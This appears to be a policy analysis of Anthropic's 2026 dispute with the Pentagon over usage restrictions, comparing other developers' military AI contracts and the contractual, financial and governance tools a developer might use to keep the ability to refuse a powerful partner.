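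The Pentagon's need for Anthropic's models may have made the dispute worse. Anthropic's restrictions would have mattered less to the Pentagon if it had already had several other models on its classified systems. Hegseth wrote that the armed forces would never be "held hostage" by technology companies, which is how a hold-up looks to the customer. Mutual dependence can therefore also convince the stronger party that it has to end its reliance on the other.

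The government also continued to want Anthropic's newest technology. In April Anthropic offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software vulnerabilities. Judge Lin thought this interest was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It also shows that the government's dependence on Anthropic varied by task, since officials could replace Claude in military planning and still want Mythos for cyber defence.

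### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It put the total loss at several billion dollars in 2026 alone. By September the company said the designation had already cost it billions, Military Times reports. No court has calculated the actual loss, and Anthropic had an interest in giving a high figure because it had to show that the measures were harming it.

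The company's quarterly revenue nevertheless more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. On 19 November it listed on Nasdaq, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest sum any company had raised in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul. The shares closed that day at $97.17 but had fallen to about $88 before trading opened on 20 November, the day of Michael's interview. It is unclear whether he contributed to the fall.

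The government pointed to Anthropic's growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation. Judge Lin gave this little weight because most of the growth came after her injunction of 26 March. Sales might also have risen faster without the dispute. If fourth-quarter revenue matched the third quarter's total of almost $17 billion, Anthropic would take in about $50 billion in 2026. Even a loss of $5 billion from the dispute could be hard to detect in that total.

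Anthropic's growth after March is better evidence about the narrower designation, which the D.C. Circuit never suspended. The company became several times larger while the Pentagon had the power to exclude it from military contracts. That power was limited in practice, since Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. Still, Anthropic could evidently survive exclusion from military work alone. Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors was potentially far more damaging, because it could have applied to Anthropic's cloud providers. Judge Lin blocked it after only four weeks, so its effect over a year is unknown.

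### What one refusal shows about willingness

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case so far of an AI developer restricting a powerful partner despite a known risk of retaliation. Hegseth had described the punishment in advance and set a deadline, so Anthropic couldn't have thought retaliation was unlikely. In the inequality V > p × L, the probability of retaliation (p) was close to 1, and the resulting loss (L) was potentially far larger than the contract.

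Anthropic did not necessarily value its two restrictions at several billion dollars, because it may have expected the courts to block the worst of the measures. If it thought all the measures together would lose it $5 billion, and gave the courts an even chance of preventing most of that loss, its expected loss would have been around $2.5 billion. It may also have doubted that Hegseth could legally carry out such a broad threat. Judge Lin's rulings later showed that both beliefs would have been reasonable, but the emails she described don't show how Anthropic estimated its risk.

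The value of refusing is just as hard to separate into its parts. Anthropic said that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its leaders had also argued publicly for such limits, so dropping them under a deadline would have damaged its credibility with employees and customers. Either principle or concern for reputation could therefore explain the refusal. The difference matters for predicting what Anthropic will do next time, because concern for reputation is a reason to refuse only when others would learn of the decision.

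Giving in might not have ended the threat either. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. Anthropic had no reason to know this in February, because Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid punishment. But companies have less reason to comply with a partner that would punish them either way.

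The refusal is strong evidence against the claim that a developer will always give way when a government can hurt it badly. It is weaker evidence about ordinary commercial dependence, because Anthropic could carry on without the Pentagon's money but not easily without Amazon's or Google's machines. The Pentagon's demand was also public and concerned killing and surveillance, subjects on which a developer can expect some support. Anthropic would be in a very different position if a cloud provider asked for a quiet exemption.

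Anthropic also gave up more than the public dispute suggested, agreeing to drop most of the restrictions in its military policy before it refused anything. Dependence could explain this, since a developer that relies on a partner would be expected to give up rules it values only moderately. But Anthropic may have thought those rules unnecessary for a military customer with its own laws and oversight. Judge Lin's account of the negotiations does not list the restrictions Anthropic offered to give up, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic valued them.

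## What other developers accepted, and whether one refusal matters

While Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, Elon Musk's xAI accepted them, agreeing to let the military use its model, Grok, for all lawful purposes, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February. OpenAI signed four days later, within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, and Google followed in late April. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists seven suppliers by 1 May, and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* adds an eighth, Oracle.

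### What the terms contain

OpenAI's terms are the best documented. The company published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added a clause on surveillance on 2 March. The Intercept then sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes them.

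Google has not confirmed its terms. The Information reported them from one anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also cites a source confirming the "all lawful use" standard. Even less is public about xAI.

| | OpenAI | Google (as reported) | xAI (as reported) |
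|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Named exclusions | Deliberate surveillance of Americans; independently directing autonomous weapons, or taking other high-stakes decisions, where the rules require a human | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | None reported |
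| Who decides whether a use is excluded | The Pentagon first; OpenAI can end the contract over a breach | The Pentagon; Google has no veto over lawful operations | Presumably the Pentagon |
| What the developer can see or switch off | OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers on a cloud-only system, with cleared staff involved | Visibility unknown; Google must help adjust safety settings on request | Unknown |
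| What remains secret | The full contract, including its section on oversight | The full classified contract | Almost everything |

OpenAI's contract of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents. But by 8 September the government had not released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison covers documents from different stages of the work.

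Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He also thought Google would have to remove a safeguard if it blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

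Each agreement may also cover only part of a company's dealings with the military. OpenAI says that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its models. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

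Version P00003 of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows that the Pentagon wanted models that seldom refuse. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of the contract, also numbered P00003.

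OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the released document was the signed version, withdrew this within hours, and later said it was not the final one. The Pentagon also says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. The February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

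OpenAI's denial is fairly credible because it is specific and could easily be disproved if the signed contract were released. If it is true, OpenAI rejected a Pentagon request in private and suffered no known punishment. That fits Judge Lin's view that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But OpenAI had also accepted the "any lawful use" standard, so it was refusing much less than Anthropic was.

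### How an exclusion can exclude nothing

When a contract permits every lawful use but excludes one, such as domestic surveillance of Americans, the exclusion could cover all such surveillance or only the kinds that are already illegal. If it covers only the illegal kinds, the government may still do everything it could have done without the exclusion.

OpenAI's first explanation of its contract supported the narrow reading. OpenAI said that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract made explicit that this was not a lawful use. The clause added in March goes further by forbidding the deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data bought from companies. The government can lawfully buy such data, so there would be little point in mentioning it if the clause only repeated the law. But the clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which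 could make the ban depend on those laws.

Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the Pentagon will mostly choose between these readings. She notes that the government interprets the terms while it uses the system, and that a supplier's legal remedies may take months or years. A supplier can end the contract, but by then the use it objects to has already happened.

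The laws and policies cited in OpenAI's contract can also change. OpenAI says this would not loosen its restrictions, because the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today". But the published clauses give a date for only one of the policies that the Pentagon could rewrite, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and that date appears in a sentence about testing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, cite Supreme Court precedent to argue that the wording does not freeze the law. The unpublished parts of the contract might settle the question.

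### A lawful but disputed surveillance programme

A Pentagon office could buy phone location records from data brokers and use a model to identify everyone who attended protests outside military bases. Legal experts told Nolan that current law allows the government to buy commercial data and analyse it with AI, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance. Critics would object that people never agreed to this when they installed an app.

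OpenAI's March clause seems to forbid the programme. But the Pentagon could argue that it was protecting its bases and had identified particular Americans only incidentally, or that one search of old records is not "tracking" or "monitoring". Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" in the clause allows such arguments.

The principles OpenAI published in July 2026 are looser on this point. In them, OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so a programme with legal approval and written limits might be acceptable. It also opposes using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, which would rule out punishing the protesters.

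Under Google's reported clause, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (quoted in CGTN, 2026). If the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the Pentagon could satisfy it by having an analyst check the list of protesters. Experts also told Nolan that the clause creates no enforceable obligation. xAI's agreement has no known exclusions, so it would presumably allow the programme as long as the programme was lawful.

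OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the military crosses its limits, because it runs the classifiers. But a classifier given only a table of coordinates may be unable to determine whose phones they came from or why the office wants the names.

### A weapon with nominal human oversight

A model in a military data centre could pick targets from drone footage for an officer who must approve each strike but has only a few seconds to decide. In a white paper quoted by Axios, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without at least a few seconds to think, a human operator can become a rubber stamp. The group wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule". At five seconds per target, one officer could still approve 720 strikes an hour, so a minimum time would not guarantee real judgement.

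Under OpenAI's contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This could be read narrowly, so that the officer's approval is enough, or broadly, so that the officer must also be able to assess the target. Dennis reports for Military.com that the relevant Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the word "appropriate" leaves the same question open.

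OpenAI's July principles support the broad reading, since they require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". But they don't require a person to decide on every action, and they don't rule out targeting. OpenAI might accept a system that chose individual targets itself if informed commanders had set the type of target, the area and the time limit. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the principles to its existing Pentagon work, but the principles are the company's own policy, and nothing published shows that the Pentagon has agreed to them.

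OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud to prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself. A model in a data centre could still draw up a target list. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through software from the contractor Palantir. OpenAI's published contract does not mention target selection. Google's reported clause explicitly covers it, but Google reportedly cannot veto a lawful operation.

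If OpenAI's classifiers blocked the targeting system, OpenAI's right to run its own safeguards would conflict with the Pentagon's right to every lawful use. Tillipman doubts that the Pentagon would accept such a block, because Hegseth told it in a January memo to use models free from such limits. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control of the cloud system might restrict the military more in practice than the clearer bans Anthropic wanted in its contract. Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon obeyed those bans.

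### If a rival would supply it anyway

With eight other suppliers available, Anthropic's refusal may have changed who serves the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon can do. This is the substitution argument against refusing. If a rival will supply the same use with probability s, and the use would cause an amount of harm H, then a refusal prevents on average

(1 − s) × H

Suppose the cloud provider's surveillance service would cause 10,000 people to be wrongly investigated. If no rival would supply a model for it, Larkspur's refusal protects all 10,000. If s is 0.9, it protects an average of 1,000.

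The chance of a substitute, s, rises quickly with the number of rivals. If each rival has a 30% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, s is 30% with one rival, 66% with three and 94% with eight. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but a customer with many possible suppliers needs only one to agree.

Substitution also lowers V, the value of a restriction in the inequality V > p × L. Larkspur expected to lose $450 million by refusing its cloud provider. Suppose it values its ban at $600 million, with $500 million for the harm prevented and $100 million for its own reputation. Without rivals, it would keep the ban. With s at 0.9, the value of the harm prevented falls to $50 million and the total to $150 million, so it would drop the ban. A willing rival may also raise p, because the provider can punish Larkspur without giving up the surveillance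 service.

One reply is that replacing a supplier takes time, even when a substitute is certain. OpenAI signed within hours of Trump's order, but according to Axios the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models two months later. If the surveillance service would have run for 36 months and a rival needs nine months to replace Larkspur, the refusal prevents a quarter of the harm even when s is 1. The delay can also do harm, because the customer may lose the model's help with work that nobody objects to.

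The substitute may also be less capable. If a rival's model would do only 80% as much harm over the same period, s is 0.9 and the delay is nine months, then the share of the harm that still occurs is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54

The refusal prevents 46% of the harm, compared with 10% under the simple formula. For weapons, though, a worse model could be more dangerous. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because current models make mistakes. If the rival's model did 50% more harm through its errors, the same calculation puts total harm at 1.01 times what it would be without the refusal, a slight increase.

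A refusal can also change what rivals agree to, which the formula omits because it treats s as fixed. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's March clause to this backlash. The clause covers purchased data, where a gap in the law had worried Amodei, so Anthropic's refusal probably improved a competitor's terms. The effect didn't clearly extend to Google, whose deal two months later appears to be looser.

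Acceptance also sets a precedent. A Google researcher told Nolan that "all lawful purposes" contracts could become normal and make it harder to tighten the terms for more capable models. Google can already point out that others signed first. Eight suppliers refusing together would prevent nearly everything, even if each is right that refusing alone would prevent almost nothing.

The remaining reply is that a company is responsible for what it does, whatever others would do. A locksmith who opens a house for a burglar is not excused because another locksmith was available. This reason to refuse holds even when s is 1, but refusing then does not help the victims. The Pentagon could answer that a lawful military operation is not a burglary, and that elected officials are responsible for it. That answer is more persuasive when courts and legislators can examine the operation than when it is secret.

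OpenAI's approach suggests that a developer could instead take the contract and limit the harm from inside. If Larkspur's safeguards would block 30% of the harm and refusing would prevent only 10%, Larkspur should accept. But substitution weakens safeguards as well as refusals, because a customer with several models on the same network can send a blocked request to another one. If that works nine times in ten, Larkspur's safeguards prevent only 3% of the harm, and refusing is better. The Pentagon is now such a customer, and some of its suppliers offer open models that the Pentagon can modify.

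### Dependence, conviction or competition

The Pentagon's money does little to explain why developers accepted different terms. Each of the 2025 agreements was worth at most $200 million, which is trivial for Google, yet Google seems to have accepted looser terms than OpenAI. The developers' exposure to the government's other powers explains the difference better. Google signed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and Nolan notes that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which also launches military satellites and so has more to lose than an AI contract.

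Evidence from before the deadline suggests that developers differed in conviction. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), xAI was the only leading AI developer to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took part only to translate voice commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets. xAI may have had no objection to the Pentagon's terms. But conviction doesn't easily explain the gap between OpenAI and Google, because both say they oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's staff may also have contributed to its caution. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that the company spent months considering whether employees would accept the deployment before it joined GenAI.mil.

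OpenAI was clearly thinking about competition. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". A developer that believes this has reason to take the best terms it can get. The Pentagon encouraged this competition. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon "made sure that we had multiple different providers" after one partner refused to work the way the Pentagon wanted.

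Competition may also explain why OpenAI kept control of its safeguards while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its own. When OpenAI signed, the Pentagon was about to lose Claude and had only Grok lined up for its classified systems, so it needed OpenAI badly. By late April it needed Google less. This is an inference from the timing, since neither company has published its negotiations. xAI had at least as much bargaining power when it signed, but it is not publicly known to have obtained any restrictions.

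Competition and Hegseth's order to put the same clause in every contract therefore best explain why all three developers accepted "any lawful use". xAI was probably ready to sign first because it agreed with the terms or had no strong objection to them. For Google, the effects of dependence and competition can't be separated, because by April the government had punished a refusal and Google's rivals had already agreed.

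## What a company can do to stay able to refuse

A developer can prepare for a partner's demand by making retaliation less likely, reducing what the developer would lose, or giving the decision to people who have less to lose themselves. Each option requires the developer to spend money or give up control before it knows whether it will ever need to refuse anyone.

### Spreading clouds, chips and customers

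Using several suppliers, as Anthropic does, mainly reduces the harm of losing one, because the developer can move work to the others. It requires extra engineering, since the software has to run well on several kinds of chips, and it probably means smaller discounts, since each supplier gets a smaller order.

A contract for more computing can't replace a lost supplier until the machines are running, and local opposition or slow construction can delay a data centre. According to capefearadvisors, Anthropic has a twenty-year lease on roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which the data-centre company TeraWulf will deliver across 2027 and 2028. If a cloud provider stopped serving Anthropic in early 2027, much of that site might still be unfinished. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that when capacity arrives late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer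 computing elsewhere.

Suppose Larkspur needs 100,000 chips and rents 60,000 of them from its main provider. It signs a contract with a second company for another 60,000, to arrive in three equal yearly batches. These can fully replace the main provider's chips only once all three batches have arrived. If the provider leaves after the first batch, Larkspur will have only 60,000 of the 100,000 chips it needs, even if it has kept that batch free. A fast-growing developer will want to use new chips for new customers as soon as they arrive, which leaves none in reserve.

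Keeping spare chips idle in case a provider is lost is expensive. The chips used for training may be a cheaper reserve, since Anthropic already pauses some training during the day to serve users. A developer that lost a provider could stop training its next model for a few months and use those chips to serve paying customers. It would keep more of its revenue but might fall behind its rivals.

Diversification helps less when the suppliers share a weakness. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the filing, reports that most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, and that efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage. TSMC itself is unlikely to punish a developer over a usage policy, but in a chip shortage other clouds would have few machines to offer, so a cloud provider's threat to drop the developer would be more serious.

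One government can also put pressure on several suppliers at once. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic came up when Hegseth met Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips. Other investors stayed silent too, although one said Anthropic had requested this. A developer can't count on its commercial partners to protect it from a government they also serve.

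According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic could withstand losing most of them individually, but the three clouds still handle nearly half its sales. To reduce that share, a developer has to persuade customers to buy directly. If Larkspur's provider keeps 16 cents of every dollar, Larkspur could offer direct buyers a 10% discount and still receive 90 cents instead of 84, before the cost of extra sales staff. But a price-parity term, which at least one cloud provider has sought from a developer, could forbid the discount.

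The partner can diversify as well. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". The Pentagon had reason to exaggerate during a public quarrel, but if the figure is right, it had made itself less vulnerable in under four months. A partner with other suppliers loses less by retaliating, so the developer's own diversification may only offset the partner's.

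### A ceiling on one partner's share

Accountants have a rule for limiting dependence on a client. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) sets it out for auditors of public-interest entities, such as listed companies. (IESBA is the international board that writes the profession's ethics code.) The rule applies in stages:

1. If one such client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant check the second year's audit before it issues its opinion. If the check would reduce the threat to the firm's independence enough, the firm must arrange it.
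2. If the client stays above 15% for five years in a row, the firm must stop auditing it after the fifth year's opinion.
3. The firm may continue only for a compelling reason of public interest, such as a lack of other firms able to do the work. A regulator or professional body has to agree, and an outside accountant must check every later audit in advance.

For other audit clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and crossing it leads to an outside review but doesn't force the auditor to leave. *Fees charged to audit clients*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists both the 15% threshold and mandatory disclosure of fees. No large AI developer is known to have adopted a similar limit.

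Anthropic would already exceed the 15% limit. Three clouds together bring in 48% of its revenue, so at least one must bring in 16% or more, and in 2025 either Amazon or Google must have handled more than 23%. If the same cloud stayed above 15% in both years, the duty to consider an outside review would apply in 2026, and the duty to part would follow after 2029. Dividing the sales evenly among the three clouds wouldn't bring them within the limit, because at 15% each they could carry only 45% of revenue.

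This calculation depends on counting the clouds as clients. If Anthropic counted only the companies that use Claude, it would pass easily, since none accounts for more than 10% of its revenue. The accountants' code suggests that both the clouds and these companies matter. Under the code, auditors assessing how much a fee threatens their independence should consider the significance of the client "or a third party referring the client". A cloud marketplace is similar to a referring third party.

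Larkspur, which has $10 billion in annual sales and makes 40% of them through one provider, would need to make large changes to meet a 15% ceiling. It could move $2.5 billion of those sales to other channels, or hold the provider's sales at $4 billion until its other revenue grew from $6 billion to almost $23 billion. If it moved the sales, a nine-month break with the provider would cost it about $560 million instead of $1.5 billion. It could then keep rules that it considers worth the smaller loss but not the larger one.

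Larkspur would find the same ceiling harder to meet for computing, because it would need at least seven suppliers and three companies hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. It would probably ask for the public-interest exception. In auditing, someone other than the firm has to approve that exception, but a developer that sets its own ceiling can waive it, and is most likely to do so when a partner is pressing for more business.

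The outside review may therefore be more useful than the ceiling. A reviewer who does no business with the provider could examine every exemption Larkspur granted the provider, every investigation Larkspur closed and every change to the rules the provider had to follow. This wouldn't reduce what Larkspur would lose if the relationship ended, but it would make concessions harder to hide. The review would cost little compared with the sales Larkspur might lose under a ceiling, although the provider might object to an outsider reading its contract.

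IESBA also warns that a client that is unimportant to a whole firm can be very important to one partner or office, and suggests making sure the fees don't significantly influence that partner's pay. For a developer, this means an executive who earns a bonus on sales to a cloud provider shouldn't decide whether the provider has broken the rules.

No ceiling on revenue would have identified the Pentagon as a risk, since its power over Anthropic didn't come from its purchases.

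### Cash reserves

A developer with enough cash can survive losing a partner and pay for replacements, though cash doesn't prevent retaliation. Investors paid more than $107 billion in Anthropic's November share sale and private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion went to founders who sold shares, leaving some $105 billion for the company before fees. That and the $132 billion it held at the end of September would cover more than three years of purchase commitments and leases at the coming year's rate, up from almost two before the sale.

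The private placements made up $26 billion of the total, and the buyers included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so part of the reserve came from partners Anthropic might need protection from. But once they have paid for their shares, they can't take the money back. Hindustan Times reports that Google could buy up to $10 billion of stock through a private placement, and that any purchase would reduce the amount still available to Anthropic under an earlier financing agreement with Google. A purchase would therefore replace money Google had only promised with money Anthropic holds.

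Having many investors also helps a company stay able to refuse. In early 2026 the venture firm 1789 Capital, where one of President Trump's sons is a partner, considered investing in Anthropic but declined for ideological reasons, according to Mint's *‘Woke’ AI spat escalates between Pentagon and Anthropic*. Other investors provided the $30 billion Anthropic wanted. A developer that relied on one or two backers would have had more reason to avoid offending them.

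To raise a large reserve, a developer has to sell part of the company, and it can't spend the money on research while keeping it in reserve. The reserve also won't help if no supplier has machines available. Anthropic's short-term contracts in the third quarter show that a rich developer can find some extra capacity quickly, but replacing Amazon or Google would take far more.

### Terms to agree before signing

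Larkspur can get the best terms before it signs with a provider, while other cloud providers are still competing for its business. The provider gives up little by accepting a ban on surveillance at that stage, because it hasn't yet built a tracking service. It may still want a higher fee or a longer commitment in return. An early ban may also make the provider less likely to retaliate, since Larkspur would be enforcing a rule the provider had accepted rather than imposing a new one.

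But the ban lasts only as long as the contract. Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's February 2026 statement that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had "never been included in our contracts" with the Pentagon. The Pentagon still demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. Larkspur could ask for a clause that extends its ban to renewals and new products, although a determined partner could still let the contract end.

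Five other terms could help Larkspur enforce the ban or limit the damage from a dispute:

| Term | What it would do | Cost or weakness | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | Make the provider put Larkspur's policy in its own customers' contracts and act on breaches | The provider loses some sales and may want compensation | Amazon has Bedrock customers accept the developer's licence |
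| Audit right | Let an agreed inspector look for breaches in the provider's records | Customers with strict confidentiality rules may leave | Anthropic's data-sharing condition for Claude Fable 5, which covers Amazon's customers |
| Suspension | Let Larkspur stop one service during an investigation while the rest continue | Larkspur may owe damages if its suspicion is wrong | Microsoft disabled some services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry |
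| Wind-down | Make both sides continue for a fixed period after either decides to leave | Each side stays tied to a partner it no longer trusts | OpenAI first offered Cursor about eleven weeks |
| Neutral party | Let an independent panel decide whether a breach occurred | Larkspur gives up the final word | The panel that was to confirm AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft, which never had to rule |

The six-month wind-down would reduce the loss most. Larkspur needs nine months to replace its provider, so it would be without service for only three, and its loss would fall from $1.5 billion to about $500 million. But Larkspur would also have to keep supplying a provider that it had accused of breaking the ban, so it should ask for the right to suspend the surveillance service immediately as well as the wind-down.

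Retaliation is less likely if Larkspur suspends one service and a neutral panel decides whether the provider broke the rule, and that is the main benefit of both measures. Suspending one service harms the provider much less than ending the whole agreement, so the provider has less reason to respond by leaving. If the panel finds that the provider broke the rule, the provider can't easily portray Larkspur as unreasonable. The panel would have to rule quickly, because a ruling that takes a year would do little for people under surveillance in the meantime.

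### What a government buyer can refuse

A government can refuse any of these terms and buy from someone else. In its negotiations with Anthropic, the Pentagon was willing to tighten its wording but not to give up a use it wanted. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, drawing on reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic, says that on the last day the Pentagon was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate" that would have let it reinterpret its commitments later. But it still wanted to analyse bulk commercial data about Americans, including their location and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law in return for a binding guarantee that the commercial data would be off limits, but the Pentagon refused.

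Of the five terms in the table, a wind-down is the one a government has most reason to accept, because it also protects the buyer. Trump's order against Anthropic gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to replace Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission, rather than restrictions, to pass through to contractors and subcontractors, who would also have been covered by its "all lawful uses" clause. The Pentagon could block an audit by refusing access to classified networks, although OpenAI says its cleared staff are involved in its deployment there.

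Suspension is probably the hardest term for a military to accept. Financial Express' *Anthropic out, OpenAI in* quotes Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and a right to stop service during an operation would come close to such a veto. Israel reportedly ruled out suspension in the Nimbus contract. A government could object to a private panel on similar grounds, because the panel might have to judge a secret operation.

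US procurement law leaves room for negotiation. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and concluded that they prefer flexible, negotiated contracts to the Pentagon's traditional ones. He recommended that the Pentagon make more use of "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many standard procurement rules. But even under a more flexible contract, the government could still designate the developer a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.

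### Who holds the votes

A partner that owns voting shares in a developer could try to replace directors who restrict it. Anthropic has largely removed this danger by giving its strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, non-voting Class N shares. According to Anthropic's amended filing, these generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The lack of voting rights protects Anthropic better than the limits on the size of Amazon's and Google's stakes, which both companies can waive.

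Anthropic's seven founders control a company that holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to use that vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can outvote every other shareholder on those matters. This lets them accept losses that other investors might not. In its filing, Anthropic warns those investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

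The founders can also give in to pressure, and they have money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of more than 240 million shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they would personally lose if a refusal hurt the share price. But a founder who hopes to fund good causes still has a reason to want the shares to be valuable.

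Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial interest in the company would also have power over it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may put the public interest ahead of profit, but it explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this status doesn't make its directors accountable to the public. The trust is meant to make them accountable through a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It is designed to have five trustees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah as its chair. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reported its newest appointment in October. thezvi regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

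The trust has only indirect control over a dispute with a partner. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 filing either. If Amodei gave a cloud provider a secret exemption, the trustees would have to find out about it, then either persuade the directors to reverse it or replace those directors. Hegseth's February ultimatum expired after three days, which would have left little time for this.

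Others can also overrule the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The 2026 filing answers part of this criticism. As thezvi reads it, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote through another special class of shares, and how many votes they have depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Amazon and Google would have no general vote on this, but the trust still can't keep a restriction in place if the founders and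 employees both want to drop it.

### Whether these bodies have upheld a restriction

None of these bodies is publicly known to have upheld a restriction against a major partner. The founders' special share did not yet exist when Anthropic refused the Pentagon. The trust may have supported the refusal privately, but public accounts credit Amodei and his management. The Decoder reports that Emil Michael asked to speak to Amodei minutes before the deadline and learned that he was meeting his leadership team.

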